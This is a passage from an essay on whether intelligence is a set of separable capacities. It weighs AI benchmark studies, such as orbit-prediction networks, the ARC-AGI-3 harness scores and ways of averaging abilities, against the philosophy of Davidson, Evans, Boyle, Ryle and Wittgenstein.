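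The network could do one part of navigation, and it lost much of that ability when conditions changed slightly, so it would be wrong to describe it as fully able to navigate but lacking a map. The study is better evidence that a high score can hide a missing capacity than that navigation and world models are separable.

### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues asked whether a network that predicts well has also learned why things happen. They trained one on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict their next positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to work out the gravitational force on each planet.

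The network did badly at the new task, which would be easy for a student who had predicted the orbits from Newton's law, because the law states the force. When the researchers looked for the formula that best matched the network's answers, they got a law of gravity that made no physical sense and that changed with the sample of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb that worked for predicting positions but didn't transfer.

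Astronomers, too, could predict orbits before they could explain them. Johannes Kepler used ellipses to predict where a planet would be, decades before Isaac Newton gave the law of force. The network's failure therefore shows that predicting orbits doesn't require Newton's law, but not that the network had no world model in the broad sense. However, nothing in the task involved acting on a planet, so accurate prediction didn't guarantee that the network could work out what would happen if someone moved one.

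Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure depended on how the network was set up. They had their network predict positions as continuous quantities instead of choosing from a fixed set of symbols, and they added noise during training to make it tolerate small errors. With these changes, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force. This makes sense because a planet's last two positions reveal its speed and direction, and Newton's law requires no earlier positions.

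The reply shows that such networks can learn the underlying law, but it also confirms that a network can predict well without learning it. The networks in the study could predict the positions correctly in Kepler's way or in Newton's, and the researchers' choices determined which way they used.

### One model, two scores

In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a player must work out the rules and goal of each unfamiliar interactive environment, which is like a small video game without instructions. People can solve all of the environments, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%.

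In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, the foundation reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows a model what is happening and carries out its actions. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the other uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once.

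The lower score is odd given Astra's performance in mathematics. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% in the same month on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose problems almost no one can solve. We would expect a person who could solve them to have no trouble with a simple game.

The gap between the two harnesses raises the question of what the test measures. Suppose a detective solves 63% of her cases from memory and nearly all of them when she can keep a notebook. We could say that the notebook reveals how well she reasons when memory doesn't limit her, or that it supplies a memory she lacks, so the higher figure belongs to her and the notebook together. Both descriptions are accurate, but they describe different systems. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, which is sensible because other companies'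 models don't have OpenAI's harness.

Krakauer prefers to include a model's tools when assessing its intelligence. He compares testing the model without them to testing a literate person and forbidding her to write anything down, and he concludes that intelligence belongs to the individual and the tools together. That is reasonable for someone deciding what a product can do. It is less helpful for finding out which capacities depend on each other, because that requires changing one part while leaving the rest alone.

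If the harness was the only difference between them, the two Astra scores come close to such an experiment. Changing how the system kept track of its past raised its score by 37 points. This suggests that success in unfamiliar environments depends heavily on something like memory, however well the model reasons.

Models that score high on such benchmarks don't always do well elsewhere. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) found that models' results on the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks differed considerably from their results on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that testers should measure generality, as average performance over a range of tasks, rather than try to measure an underlying intelligence.

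They are right that we can record how widely a system succeeds without assuming a hidden trait. But an average over tasks still needs weights, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. Their second measure gives a higher score to a system whose successes are close together in difficulty, which can make a less capable system count as more general. If a system solves everything up to difficulty H and nothing beyond, its generality by their formula is √(12/H³). That is 3.5 when H is 1 and 0.4 when H is 4, so the less capable system scores eight times higher.

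### How to add up uneven abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues' total for their ten equally weighted abilities is an arithmetic mean. Fourati objects that a high score in one ability can then make up for a complete absence of another. The geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, does not allow this. The harmonic mean, which divides n by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, is harsher on low scores than either. With three abilities:

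| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

For the last system, the arithmetic mean is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0)/3 = 0.6, the same as for the first. The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0, which is 0.

Which mean is appropriate depends on the tasks. Each score can be read as a chance of success. If every task needs just one of the three abilities, and each ability comes up equally often, the first and last systems both succeed 60% of the time, as the arithmetic mean suggests. If every task needs all three, the chances multiply. The first system succeeds 22% of the time, the second 8% and the last never, and the geometric mean puts them in the right order. Real work includes both kinds of task. A system with no long-term memory can translate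 a letter but can't manage a client's affairs for a year.

The choice therefore reflects how often tasks combine abilities, not whether one ability could exist without another.

In Fourati's family of means, an exponent p sets the penalty for low scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, 0 the geometric mean and −1 the harmonic mean. His combined measure averages these means over all values of p from −1 to 1. By his formula, a system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would score about 38%, compared with 90% on the arithmetic mean.

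A single score of zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero whatever the other scores are, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. GPT-5, which scores zero for long-term memory storage, then gets a geometric mean of 16%. This result depends heavily on the replacement value. A billionth would give 8%, and keeping the zero would give 0%.

Small improvements near zero also have large effects on the geometric mean. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for long-term memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its plain average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would jump from 16% to about 55%. Gaining some long-term memory may well be worth more than three points, but it is harder to believe that it would more than triple a system's general intelligence.

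Fourati supports his measure by noting that it gives GPT-5 a score of 24%, close to the 18% GPT-5 Pro scored on the benchmark ARC-AGI-2, and gives GPT-4 a score of 7%, close to the 6% GPT-4 scored on a different set of hard reasoning tasks. This is weak support because he uses a different benchmark for each model, and percentages on unrelated scales can be close by accident.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index infers the difficulty of each benchmark from the pattern of models' results. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and has no maximum. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Placing people on the same scale is harder. *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index*, a LessWrong post, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty suits both. It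 therefore tries four dimensions of skill instead of one. This supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning that a scale that works within one kind of agent may fail when used to compare different kinds.

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework compares a system with a sample of people on each of ten faculties and presents the results as a profile. This avoids having to choose a mean to combine the scores, and it would make a lack of memory easy to see. But two systems with the same profile could differ in how their abilities depend on one another, just as two networks can predict the same orbits when only one of them uses a law of force.

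## The argument that thoughts and abilities come only as a whole

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody could have just one belief, or have beliefs without desires. This is a form of holism, the view that a belief, meaning or capacity can exist only as part of a larger system of them. Davidson thought the link between thoughts followed from what a thought is, so it would hold in any mind, whereas test scores and brain injuries can show only that abilities are linked in particular people or machines. If holism extends to abilities such as planning and causal reasoning, engineers can't build a mind by adding those abilities one at a time.

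### Barking up the wrong tree

Davidson developed the argument in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982). In the later paper he took a test case from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog does not see this, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm thought they would almost surely be right.

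Davidson doubted that the dog believed the cat went up the oak. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, because she might not know how old the oak is. Davidson found it hard to make sense of asking which of these the dog believes. He also asked whether the dog could believe that the thing in front of it was a tree. That belief seems to require others, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn. No single one of these is required, but if the dog had none of them, we would have no reason to say that its belief was about a tree.

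His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A belief is the belief it is because of its links to other beliefs.
2. So nobody can have just one belief.
3. Some of the links are logical, so a believer must be largely consistent. If someone's beliefs about a cat contradicted one another at every turn, nothing would make them beliefs about a cat.
4. Beliefs affect what a creature does only in combination with desires, so a believer must also want things and act for reasons.
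5. So beliefs, desires and intentions come only as a "matched set", and only a largely rational creature has any of them.

Davidson accepted that people make mistakes in reasoning. He pointed out that the logicians Gottlob Frege and W. V. Quine both wrote books based on inconsistent logics. But he thought only someone who mostly reasons well could make a mistake in reasoning.

Decision theory, which Davidson saw as a tidy version of how people ordinarily explain actions, makes the fourth premise clearer. Suppose a man takes an umbrella whenever p × d is greater than 1, where p is the probability he gives to rain, d is how much he minds getting wet, and 1 is the bother of carrying the umbrella. If he takes it today, he may think rain is fairly likely and mind getting wet moderately (0.5 × 3 = 1.5), or think rain is unlikely and hate getting wet (0.1 × 15 = 1.5). To find out which, an observer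 has to watch many of his choices and assume they are consistent. The observer in Richens and colleagues' theorem had an easier task, having set the agent's goals and needing to work out only its probabilities.

Davidson's rule for interpreting people is called the principle of charity. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that it came to have two parts. The interpreter assumes that a speaker's beliefs are largely true and that the speaker is largely rational. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes how Davidson later treated the need to interpret a person as rational as an essential feature of belief itself.

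That step is open to question, because a creature might have beliefs that no one could work out, just as a coded letter can have a meaning even if nobody can break the code. Davidson answered that thoughts are by nature states that people are equipped to interpret, so anything we could not interpret is not thought. Anyone who finds that too strong can accept that interpreters need a rational pattern to work with and still say that the dog believes something.

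### How many other beliefs

In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked an earlier step in the argument. They argue that even if no belief can exist alone, it doesn't follow that a believer needs a great many. Being a sibling, for example, requires only one other sibling.

They also noticed that "a belief needs other beliefs" can mean two things. It may mean that a believer must have some other beliefs, whatever they are, or that she must have particular ones. The weaker claim is easy to accept, but it would allow a creature to have only a handful of beliefs. The stronger claim requires a list of the necessary beliefs, and Davidson said that there was no fixed list.

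Holists often use Quine to try to argue that if a thought depends on some other beliefs, it depends on most of them. Quine denied that there is a principled line between beliefs that fix what "cat" means and beliefs that merely happen to be about cats. If some beliefs about cats help to fix the meaning, and no line separates them from the rest, perhaps they all do. Fodor and Lepore rightly replied that this doesn't follow. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the others, but that doesn't make every man bald. Someone who gives up the line could also conclude that no other belief is essential, which is closer to what Fodor thought. He held that a thought can be about cats because of how it is connected to cats, whatever else the thinker believes.

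Full holism also has the strange consequence that two people who disagreed about anything would have no beliefs in common, because every belief would help to fix the content of every other. They could not even disagree about whether the cat was in the oak, since each would mean something different by "cat".

Davidson's own version avoids this because it requires only many beliefs, most of them true, and no particular one. But this looser requirement makes it harder to deny that dogs have beliefs. A dog that chases cats may expect them to climb trees, stay up there for a while and scratch when cornered. It doesn't have our concept of an oak, so "the cat went up that oak" may be only the closest English sentence to what it believes.

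Davidson thought that we would soon reach beliefs we had no idea how to check for in the dog. Experiments can do better than he allowed. Someone could move the oak's smell to another tree, just as researchers changed the layout around Tolman's rats, to test whether the dog identifies the oak by smell or position. The result would not show whether the dog has the concept of a tree, but it would narrow down what the dog takes the cat to have climbed.

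### Surprise and the idea of being wrong

Davidson had a further reason for denying beliefs to dogs. He granted that mice are very good at telling cats from trees, but he held that having the concept of a cat requires understanding that something might look like a cat and not be one. In *Rational Animals* he turned this into an argument that belief requires language.

If you believe there is a coin in your pocket, then empty the pocket and find nothing, you are surprised. According to Davidson, this surprise involves coming to believe that your earlier belief was false. He held that a creature needs many beliefs to have any, and that a creature with that many must be open to this kind of surprise and so must have the concept of a belief. He then suggested that people get the idea of a true or false belief only by communicating with others about a world they share. If so, a creature without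 language has no beliefs. Davidson put the word "argument" in inverted commas when he described this reasoning, and admitted that people could challenge it at several points.

The step from belief to surprise looks weakest. If the dog sees the cat in the maple, it may run across and start barking there. It has dropped one expectation and formed another, and we need not suppose that it also judged the old one to be false. The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that "concept of belief" has several senses, and that for each sense either analysis or evidence from animals and children shows that the argument is unsound. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning partway through the argument, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

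The matched-set argument does not depend on this one. Davidson conceded that the need for a rich supply of beliefs by itself suggests only that there can't be *much* thought without language.

Infants raise a different problem, since they start with no thoughts and come to have many. In *The Emergence of Thought* (1997), Davidson wrote that the features of a mind could not emerge in sequence, and that we have no satisfactory vocabulary for the steps in between. Yet in 1990 he had called thoughtfulness a matter of degree, as it surely is in a developing child. The two remarks are compatible if the whole pattern develops gradually, with no part complete before the rest. In Van der Maas and colleagues' simulations, abilities develop this way, each growing gradually with help from the others. But if the pattern can develop gradually, a dog may have some of it. Whether to call that "belief" then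 depends partly on how complete we think the pattern must be to deserve the word.

### What a machine would need in order to think

Davidson applied these ideas to computers in two papers from 1990, both in the collection *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004). One discusses Alan Turing's test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Davidson objected that the interrogator sees too little. Even if a machine answers every question about dogs correctly, its programmer may have arranged the words so that they make sense to English speakers, in which case the words have a meaning but the machine means nothing by them. To find out whether the machine means anything, the interrogator would have to watch it dealing with dogs and other things.

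Even watching for a short time might not be enough, because Davidson thought that meaning depends on history. In his example, someone has learned the word "dog" from animals that look exactly like dogs but belong to another kind, called cogs. When the learner first meets a real dog and says "That's a dog", the learner is mistaken, because the word as he uses it applies to cogs. Davidson concluded that a computer that has never had any dealings with dogs can't mean dog by the word. He even accepted that if lightning struck a rotten log and by chance produced an exact physical copy of him, the copy would have no thoughts.

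Kuczynski, in *Davidson on Turing*, calls the reasoning fallacious but grants that some concepts involve a causal tie to their objects. The objection is persuasive, since an architect can think about a bridge that nobody has built yet. A machine might likewise acquire many concepts by description, as long as it had other concepts to describe things with.

The companion paper, *Representation and Interpretation*, argues directly for holism. Davidson argued that a chess computer doesn't really want to win, because wanting to win requires some idea of what winning is in any activity, and other desires that can compete with this one. Nor does a computer know that a flight leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30 if it has no idea what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week.

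Davidson saw nothing in principle to stop engineers from supplying the missing background, or an artefact from thinking. He objected to crediting a machine with one thought at a time. Language models can explain what flights and Tuesdays are, so they meet more of his demand for background information than the computers he knew did. It is much less clear that they have competing desires or the kind of history he required.

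### The generality constraint

The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a more limited kind of holism in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). According to his generality constraint, anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. If the walker can think that the footbridge is closed and that the weir is dangerous, she can also think that the footbridge is dangerous, whether or not she believes it. Evans excluded combinations that make no sense, such as an angry Tuesday.

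Evans saw a thought as the joint exercise of two abilities: the ability to think of a particular thing, such as a particular footbridge, and the ability to think of something as having a property, such as being dangerous. Someone with both can combine them, and can combine each with other such abilities. If a person can think of 10 things and 20 properties, and every pairing makes sense, those 30 abilities yield 200 thoughts. Anyone who can think 199 of them can also think the last, unless something other than a missing concept gets in the way.

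Evans's constraint gives a sharper test for animals than Davidson's. Some monkeys make different alarm calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and the others respond by hiding, running or climbing. Davidson denied that the monkeys have beliefs about these animals. To apply Evans's constraint, we could ask whether a monkey that can represent a snake in the grass and an eagle in a tree can also represent a snake in a tree. If it can recombine only a few things and places, it has a small grid of thoughts, and the constraint sets no minimum size for the grid.

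The constraint supports the idea that thought has separate parts as much as the idea that it forms a whole. Thoughts come in groups because the abilities behind them are separate enough to recombine. If the walker forgets that the weir exists, she loses every thought about the weir but keeps all her thoughts about the footbridge.

### Reason as an added layer

Davidson and Evans wrote about what it takes to have thoughts. Matthew Boyle (2016), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, asks how reason is related to the perception and desire that people seem to share with other animals. On an additive theory, perceiving and wanting are the same sort of thing in a person as in a dog, and a person also has a separate capacity to monitor and regulate them. On a transformative theory, which Boyle prefers, being rational changes what perceiving and wanting are.

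Boyle raises two problems for additive theories, both modelled on old objections to Descartes's separation of mind and body. The first is how an independent power of reason could interact with perception and desire in the right way. When the walker sees the barrier and concludes that the bridge is closed, her reason doesn't seem to impose the belief from outside. The second concerns unity. If reason merely supervises an animal that gets thirsty, why should she think "I am thirsty" rather than "it is thirsty"?

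These are good objections to the picture of a supervisor in the head. Ward, in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, finds a similar picture in recent work that explains the mind through the body's skilled dealings with its surroundings, where reasoning tends to appear as a distinct layer on top of those skills. But *Transformative Theories of Rationality* argues that, on the transformative view, if other animals don't perceive in precisely the sense that people do, they don't perceive at all, which is hard to believe of a hawk that spots a mouse from the air. According to Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, Boyle also concedes in his later work that while a basic self-awareness is essential to the human mind, the capacity for reflection is a further accomplishment.

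One ability can transform another and still be separable from it. Someone who has learned to read can hardly look at the word "stop" and see only shapes. Yet she could see for years before she learned to read, and a stroke could take away her ability to read but leave her sight. So even if Boyle is right that reason transforms perception, a person may still be able to gain or lose particular reasoning abilities while keeping others.

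### From contents to capacities

Davidson's argument is about the contents of thoughts, such as that the bridge is closed or that cats climb trees. Planning and causal reasoning are things people do with such thoughts. Even if having one thought required having a thousand others, someone could have them all and still be unable to arrange them into a plan.

Shallice and Burgess's patients come close to this. They did well on tests but could not organise a set of errands, even though they presumably had the usual web of beliefs about shops and money.

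The argument does link some capacities in their simplest forms. If believers must act for reasons, they must sometimes believe that an action will bring about something they want. Anyone with beliefs in Davidson's sense therefore has a little causal knowledge and can choose a means to an end. It doesn't follow that she can plan a month of detours, or work out whether she would have been on time had the bridge stayed open. To reach a conclusion about the full capacities, a holist would need something like this:

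1. Thoughts about what actions bring about can exist only among many other thoughts.
2. Having these thoughts consists partly in being able to use them in prediction, causal reasoning and planning.
3. So nobody can have one of these capacities in full without the others.

Davidson's argument leaves out the second premise. It has some appeal, especially to philosophers who think that understanding a thought is knowing how to use it. If the walker told us that the bridge was closed, but expected no trouble crossing it and set off as usual, we would doubt that she understood what she had said.

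But this shows only that she must be able to use the thought in *some* ways, while the conclusion requires her to be able to use it well in all of them. This is Fodor and Lepore's gap between "some" and "most" again, now applied to the uses of a thought. Someone can understand perfectly well that a bridge is closed and still be very bad at planning more than an hour ahead. A premise strong enough to link the capacities fully would also imply that Shallice and Burgess's patients didn't really understand what a shop was.

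Planning depends on prediction because comparing the outcomes of possible actions is part of what planning is. This would be true even if Fodor were right that a thinker could have a single belief without any others. A holist who wants to establish more than this dependence has to look beyond the links between beliefs, perhaps to the form of life that thinkers share, as Wittgenstein's followers would suggest.

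## Wittgenstein and Ryle on intelligence and forms of life

Davidson argued that thoughts depend on one another. Wittgenstein and the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle were more interested in what people do, and in the circumstances that lead others to call them clever, stupid or hopeful. Ryle argued against the idea that intelligence is something inside a person that causes clever behavior. Some philosophers also conclude from Wittgenstein's work that a mental capacity can exist only within a whole way of living.

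### Clever acts without a hidden source

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. The visitor has already seen it, because the University is the way these places are organised, not another building. Ryle called this a category mistake, which means treating something as the wrong kind of thing. Someone watching cricket for the first time would make the same mistake by asking which player's job it was to supply the team spirit.

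Ryle thought that people make a category mistake about intelligence when they look for a hidden event behind each clever act. When a clown trips on purpose, at the right moment and after much rehearsal, the audience admires the tripping, not a second performance inside his head. His skill is a disposition, not an event, so it can't be a hidden one. The brittleness of glass is also a disposition, and it consists in how the glass would behave if something struck it.

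For Ryle, "intelligent" describes how people do things, as do more specific words such as "careful", "inventive", "prudent" and "witty". Good results are not enough. A well-regulated clock keeps time and a circus seal can do its tricks perfectly, but neither is intelligent. Intelligent people try to get things right, notice their mistakes, build on their successes and learn from what others do. Ryle also distinguished training from drill. Drill can teach a recruit to shoulder a rifle without thinking, but reading a map takes thought even after training.

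Ryle's main argument is against the view that an act is intelligent only because of the thinking that came before it. Suppose the walker's turn upstream at the closed footbridge is intelligent only because she first thought intelligently about where to go. That thinking can also be done well or badly, so to do it intelligently she would first have had to think intelligently about how to do it, and so on without end, which means she could never begin.

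Learning rules isn't enough, because people also have to know how to apply them. A soldier who accepts every principle in Clausewitz's writings on strategy may still be a poor general. Choosing which rule to think about also takes good sense. A man rescuing a swimmer should not be thinking about a soup recipe. People can also reason well without being able to state any rules, as they did before Aristotle wrote down rules of reasoning.

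Ryle accepted that people often plan before they act. But if his argument is sound, planning is one of the things people do intelligently, and it cannot be what makes everything else they do intelligent. LeCun's description of intelligence as prediction and planning would then leave out, for example, the wit of a comedian who answers a heckler without a pause.

The regress stops if it reaches a process that is neither intelligent nor stupid. A chess program, for example, compares moves by a fixed routine and doesn't first have to choose the routine. Ryle's argument leaves room for explanations of this kind. He would have said that they explain what causes an intelligent act, not what makes it count as intelligent.

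Jerry Fodor, who wanted psychologists to explain thought by inner mechanisms, took Ryle's challenge seriously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, he found it hard in 1975 to think of an area of cognitive psychology to which Ryle's arguments would not apply. He admitted he was "in trouble" if it was a mistake to give mechanistic answers to what Ryle considered questions about concepts. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* adds that critics can't settle the dispute by appealing to inner states of grasping truths, because that assumes something Ryle rejected.

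Both kinds of answer can be right. A physicist can explain why glass is brittle, and "brittle" will still mean that it breaks easily.

### Luck, skill and hardness

Suppose a soldier hits the bull's-eye. Ryle would judge whether it was luck by watching what the soldier does when the wind strengthens or the target moves, looking at his past record, and listening to the advice he gives his neighbour. No single observation is enough, but a modest number together usually are. A drunk chess player who happens to make the best move fails the same sort of test if most of his other moves break the rules.

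Marksmanship therefore shows itself in many ways. Ryle compared such dispositions to hardness. A hard object resists pressure, makes a sharp sound when struck, hurts anyone who bumps into it, and so on.

If Ryle is right, it is a mistake to list general intelligence as another part of the mind, alongside reasoning and memory. Jensen would have agreed, since he defended *g* but denied that it was a mental process. But Ryle's point leaves open whether the parts of the mind depend on one another. Similarly, a university is not an extra building alongside its museum and lecture halls, but that doesn't settle which of its parts it needs. It could carry on without the museum, but not without any teachers or students.

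Ryle's argument also doesn't show that clever behaviour has many separate causes. Hard objects both resist pressure and make a sharp sound largely because the bonds between their atoms are strong. His argument is likewise compatible with a single feature of the brain lying behind good sense of every kind. However, he did not expect good qualities of mind always to go together. He pointed out that a person can be well informed and silly, or have a good nose for arguments and jokes but a bad head for facts.

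### Family resemblance

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Many games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it can't win or lose. Chess and tennis both take skill, but the skills are very different. Dancing in a ring is amusing but has few other features typical of games. Wittgenstein told his readers to look and see whether all games share something, rather than assume they must. He found only overlapping similarities, which he called family resemblances because members of a family resemble each other in the same way, in build, eye colour and walk.

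"Intelligent" may work in the same way. Imagine three people whose friends call them intelligent for these reasons:

| | Plans ahead | Calculates | Understands people | Improvises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess player | yes | yes | | |
| Head nurse | yes | | yes | |
| Comedian | | | yes | yes |

Each person resembles the next, but the chess player and the comedian share no features, so none is common to all three. Wittgenstein compared a concept whose instances are related in this way to a thread, which gets its strength from many overlapping fibres rather than from one fibre running its whole length. Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory explains test scores in a similar way, since the test items draw on overlapping sets of mental processes and no single process is common to all of them.

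Someone could reply that the three people do have something in common, because each has at least one of the four features. Wittgenstein called this kind of reply playing with words, and compared it to saying that something runs through a whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres.

A better reply is that all three use information to reach goals, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition requires. Wittgenstein allowed people to draw a boundary round a concept for a special purpose. Someone can define a pace as exactly 75 cm, but people could already measure a field in paces, and the definition doesn't show what they had meant by the word. Legg and Hutter's formula likewise gives researchers a precise concept related to the ordinary one, and whether it is a good replacement depends on what they want it for.

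Family resemblance explains how a word can be useful without a definition, but not whether the things it covers depend on one another. Wittgenstein's examples of such families included both games and numbers. Games don't depend on one another, so people could still play tennis if everyone gave up chess. But some numbers do depend on others, since mathematicians construct fractions from whole numbers.

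So even if "intelligent" is a family-resemblance word, planning and causal reasoning might be as separate as chess and tennis. Support for the claim that they belong together has to come from elsewhere in Wittgenstein's work.

### Forms of life

The phrase "form of life" occurs only three times in the main part of *Philosophical Investigations*. Hacker (2015), in *Forms of Life*, warns against treating it as a technical term or giving it any mystique. German writers had used it since about 1800, for everything from animal species to the customs of people who share a language. Hacker thinks the important idea is the broader one that speaking is an activity that forms part of a community's way of living.

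The first use of "form of life" is in section 19, where Wittgenstein describes a language that consists only of orders and reports in battle. He adds that to imagine a language is to imagine a form of life. Hacker doubts that anyone could coherently imagine this one. He asks why people who can shout "Look out!" in battle could not shout it when hunting, and how they would teach the language to their children. He considers this a minor weakness because Wittgenstein's point about language still holds. But the battle language is a good example of an ability that is hard to isolate, because someone who can give and follow orders in one activity could hardly be unable to do so in every other.

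In section 23 Wittgenstein lists some of the many things people do with language, which he calls language-games, including giving orders, forming and testing a hypothesis, telling a joke, solving a problem in arithmetic, translating, thanking and praying. He says new ones appear and others die out. Earlier he compares language to an old city with new suburbs, such as the symbols of chemistry. On this picture, people can add or lose one practice while most of the others stay as they are. But chemists had to be able to do many other things before they could use those symbols.

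The third use, in section 241, concerns agreement. Wittgenstein holds that people who share a language agree in their form of life, not in their opinions. Hacker explains this with the example of measuring. Two people can disagree about the length of a table only if they agree on how to use a ruler. Their results must also usually match, because if everyone got a different length, there would be no such thing as measuring. So whether one person can measure depends partly on what other people do.

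Wittgenstein extends the idea from language to the mind in other remarks. In section 281 he says that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can see or be blind, or be conscious or unconscious. It is hard to make sense of a stone in pain, but we have no such difficulty with a wriggling fly. In section 337 he says that an intention is embedded in human customs and institutions. Nobody could intend to play chess if the game did not exist, whatever was going on in their head.

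In section 250 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks why a dog can't pretend to be in pain. Someone might teach it to howl when nothing hurts, but the surroundings that would make the howling a pretence are missing. The dog has no history of lying, making excuses or being found out.

Wittgenstein's best-known example of this kind is hope. He grants that a dog can believe its master is at the door, but asks whether it can believe he will come the day after tomorrow. He suggests that only creatures that can talk can hope, because hope belongs to the complicated form of life of language users.

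Hacker considers the objection that a dog seems to hope for food when it wags its tail as its owner opens a tin. He replies that nobody can hope for what she knows to be impossible or inevitable, so a creature that hopes must grasp these limits, and for that it needs language. This is not convincing, because a dog might hope only for things that are possible and uncertain without knowing that hope has these limits, just as a child can speak grammatically without knowing any grammar. Wittgenstein's own question is harder to answer, because it is difficult to say what a dog could do today to show that it expected someone in two days rather than tomorrow.

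### From circumstances to capacities

These remarks suggest an argument against adding mental capacities one at a time:

1. We credit a creature with a mental capacity because of what it does in certain circumstances, not because of something we find inside it.
2. Those circumstances include practices and needs that it shares with others.
3. So the same movements or words in very different circumstances would not show the same capacity.
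4. So nobody can take a capacity out of its form of life and leave it unchanged.

Ryle's marksman supports the first premise. The second is true of some capacities much more than others. Hoping for a pay rise involves customs such as employment and money, but ducking under a branch involves hardly any.

The third step is plausible where the second premise is. *Artificial Forms of Life* (Sunday Grève, 2023) quotes a passage in which Wittgenstein sits in his room hoping that someone will bring him money. If one minute were cut out of this scene and put in a world without money, whatever happened in that minute would no longer be hope that someone would bring money. Similarly, a banknote would be worth nothing in a country where nobody bought or sold things.

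But it would still be the same piece of paper. Taking a capacity out of its surroundings may likewise change what we should call it but leave much of it intact. Suppose a fox also finds the footbridge closed and goes round by the weir. The fox can't read the notice, doesn't know what a month of repairs is, and hasn't promised anyone that it will arrive. The walker's planning involves all three, so she can do much that the fox can't. But both may be able to predict where the upstream path leads.

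Sunday Grève would reject even this overlap. On his reading of Wittgenstein, each capacity gets its nature from the larger pattern of activity it belongs to. A dog's fear is therefore a different state that resembles human fear, not human fear with something missing, and the same goes for seeing, eating and walking. He concludes that people and other animals have no mental states that are exactly alike.

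That may be true if "exactly alike" is strict enough, but then perhaps no two people's fears are exactly alike either. A looser comparison is more useful for deciding whether capacities are separate. If a fox and a person both use what they know about paths to get round an obstacle, they can share that ability even though it plays different parts in their lives.

The argument also doesn't show that the capacities depend on one another. At most it shows that many of them share a background, as a lamp and a radio share an electricity supply, and one could still fail without the others. Shallice and Burgess's patients could solve test problems but not organise errands, although they still lived among shops, appointments and money. A follower of Wittgenstein could rightly point out that the patients had acquired both abilities as full members of a community, but people can still lose one ability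 acquired this way and keep another.

The case for interdependence is stronger for practices than for individual people. A town would have no shops of the usual kind if nobody there could count, recognise property, or keep agreements, even if they had the other two abilities. But a customer who can't count can still buy apples if the grocer counts honestly. So a community may need a set of abilities together, although one member can lack one of them and rely on others for it.

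The argument therefore applies differently to the three capacities. Causal reasoning and world models, as defined at the outset, don't require customs. The definition of long-term planning doesn't require them either, but much human planning uses calendars, promises, savings and the expectation that other people will turn up. An animal without these might still prepare for next week, but it could not plan for a date such as the third Thursday in May.

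### Natural or cultural, one or many

Philosophers disagree about what a form of life is. In *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life* (2022), Anna Boncompagni sorts their readings by three questions. The first is whether a form of life is natural or cultural, and the second is whether there is one human form of life or many. The third is whether a form of life is something for researchers to investigate in actual societies or supplies the conditions that make meaning possible, which philosophers call the transcendental reading. Williams summarises this classification in a review in *The Human Form of Life*.

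The choice affects how closely capacities are connected. If there is a single natural form of life typical of the human species, then planning, hoping and reasoning might belong together as a matter of biology. Brain injuries would still show that a person can lose some of these capacities and keep others.

Hacker argues that forms of life are mainly cultural and that there are many of them. He points out that some societies have counted "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, many", and that this is a number system too. He doubts that the Elizabethans shared our form of life, even though they spoke English, and he thinks one can't count forms of life without first saying why one wants to know. On this reading, history shows that a people can lack one practice, such as exact counting above five, and still have a great many others, which is evidence that at least some practices can be separated from the rest.

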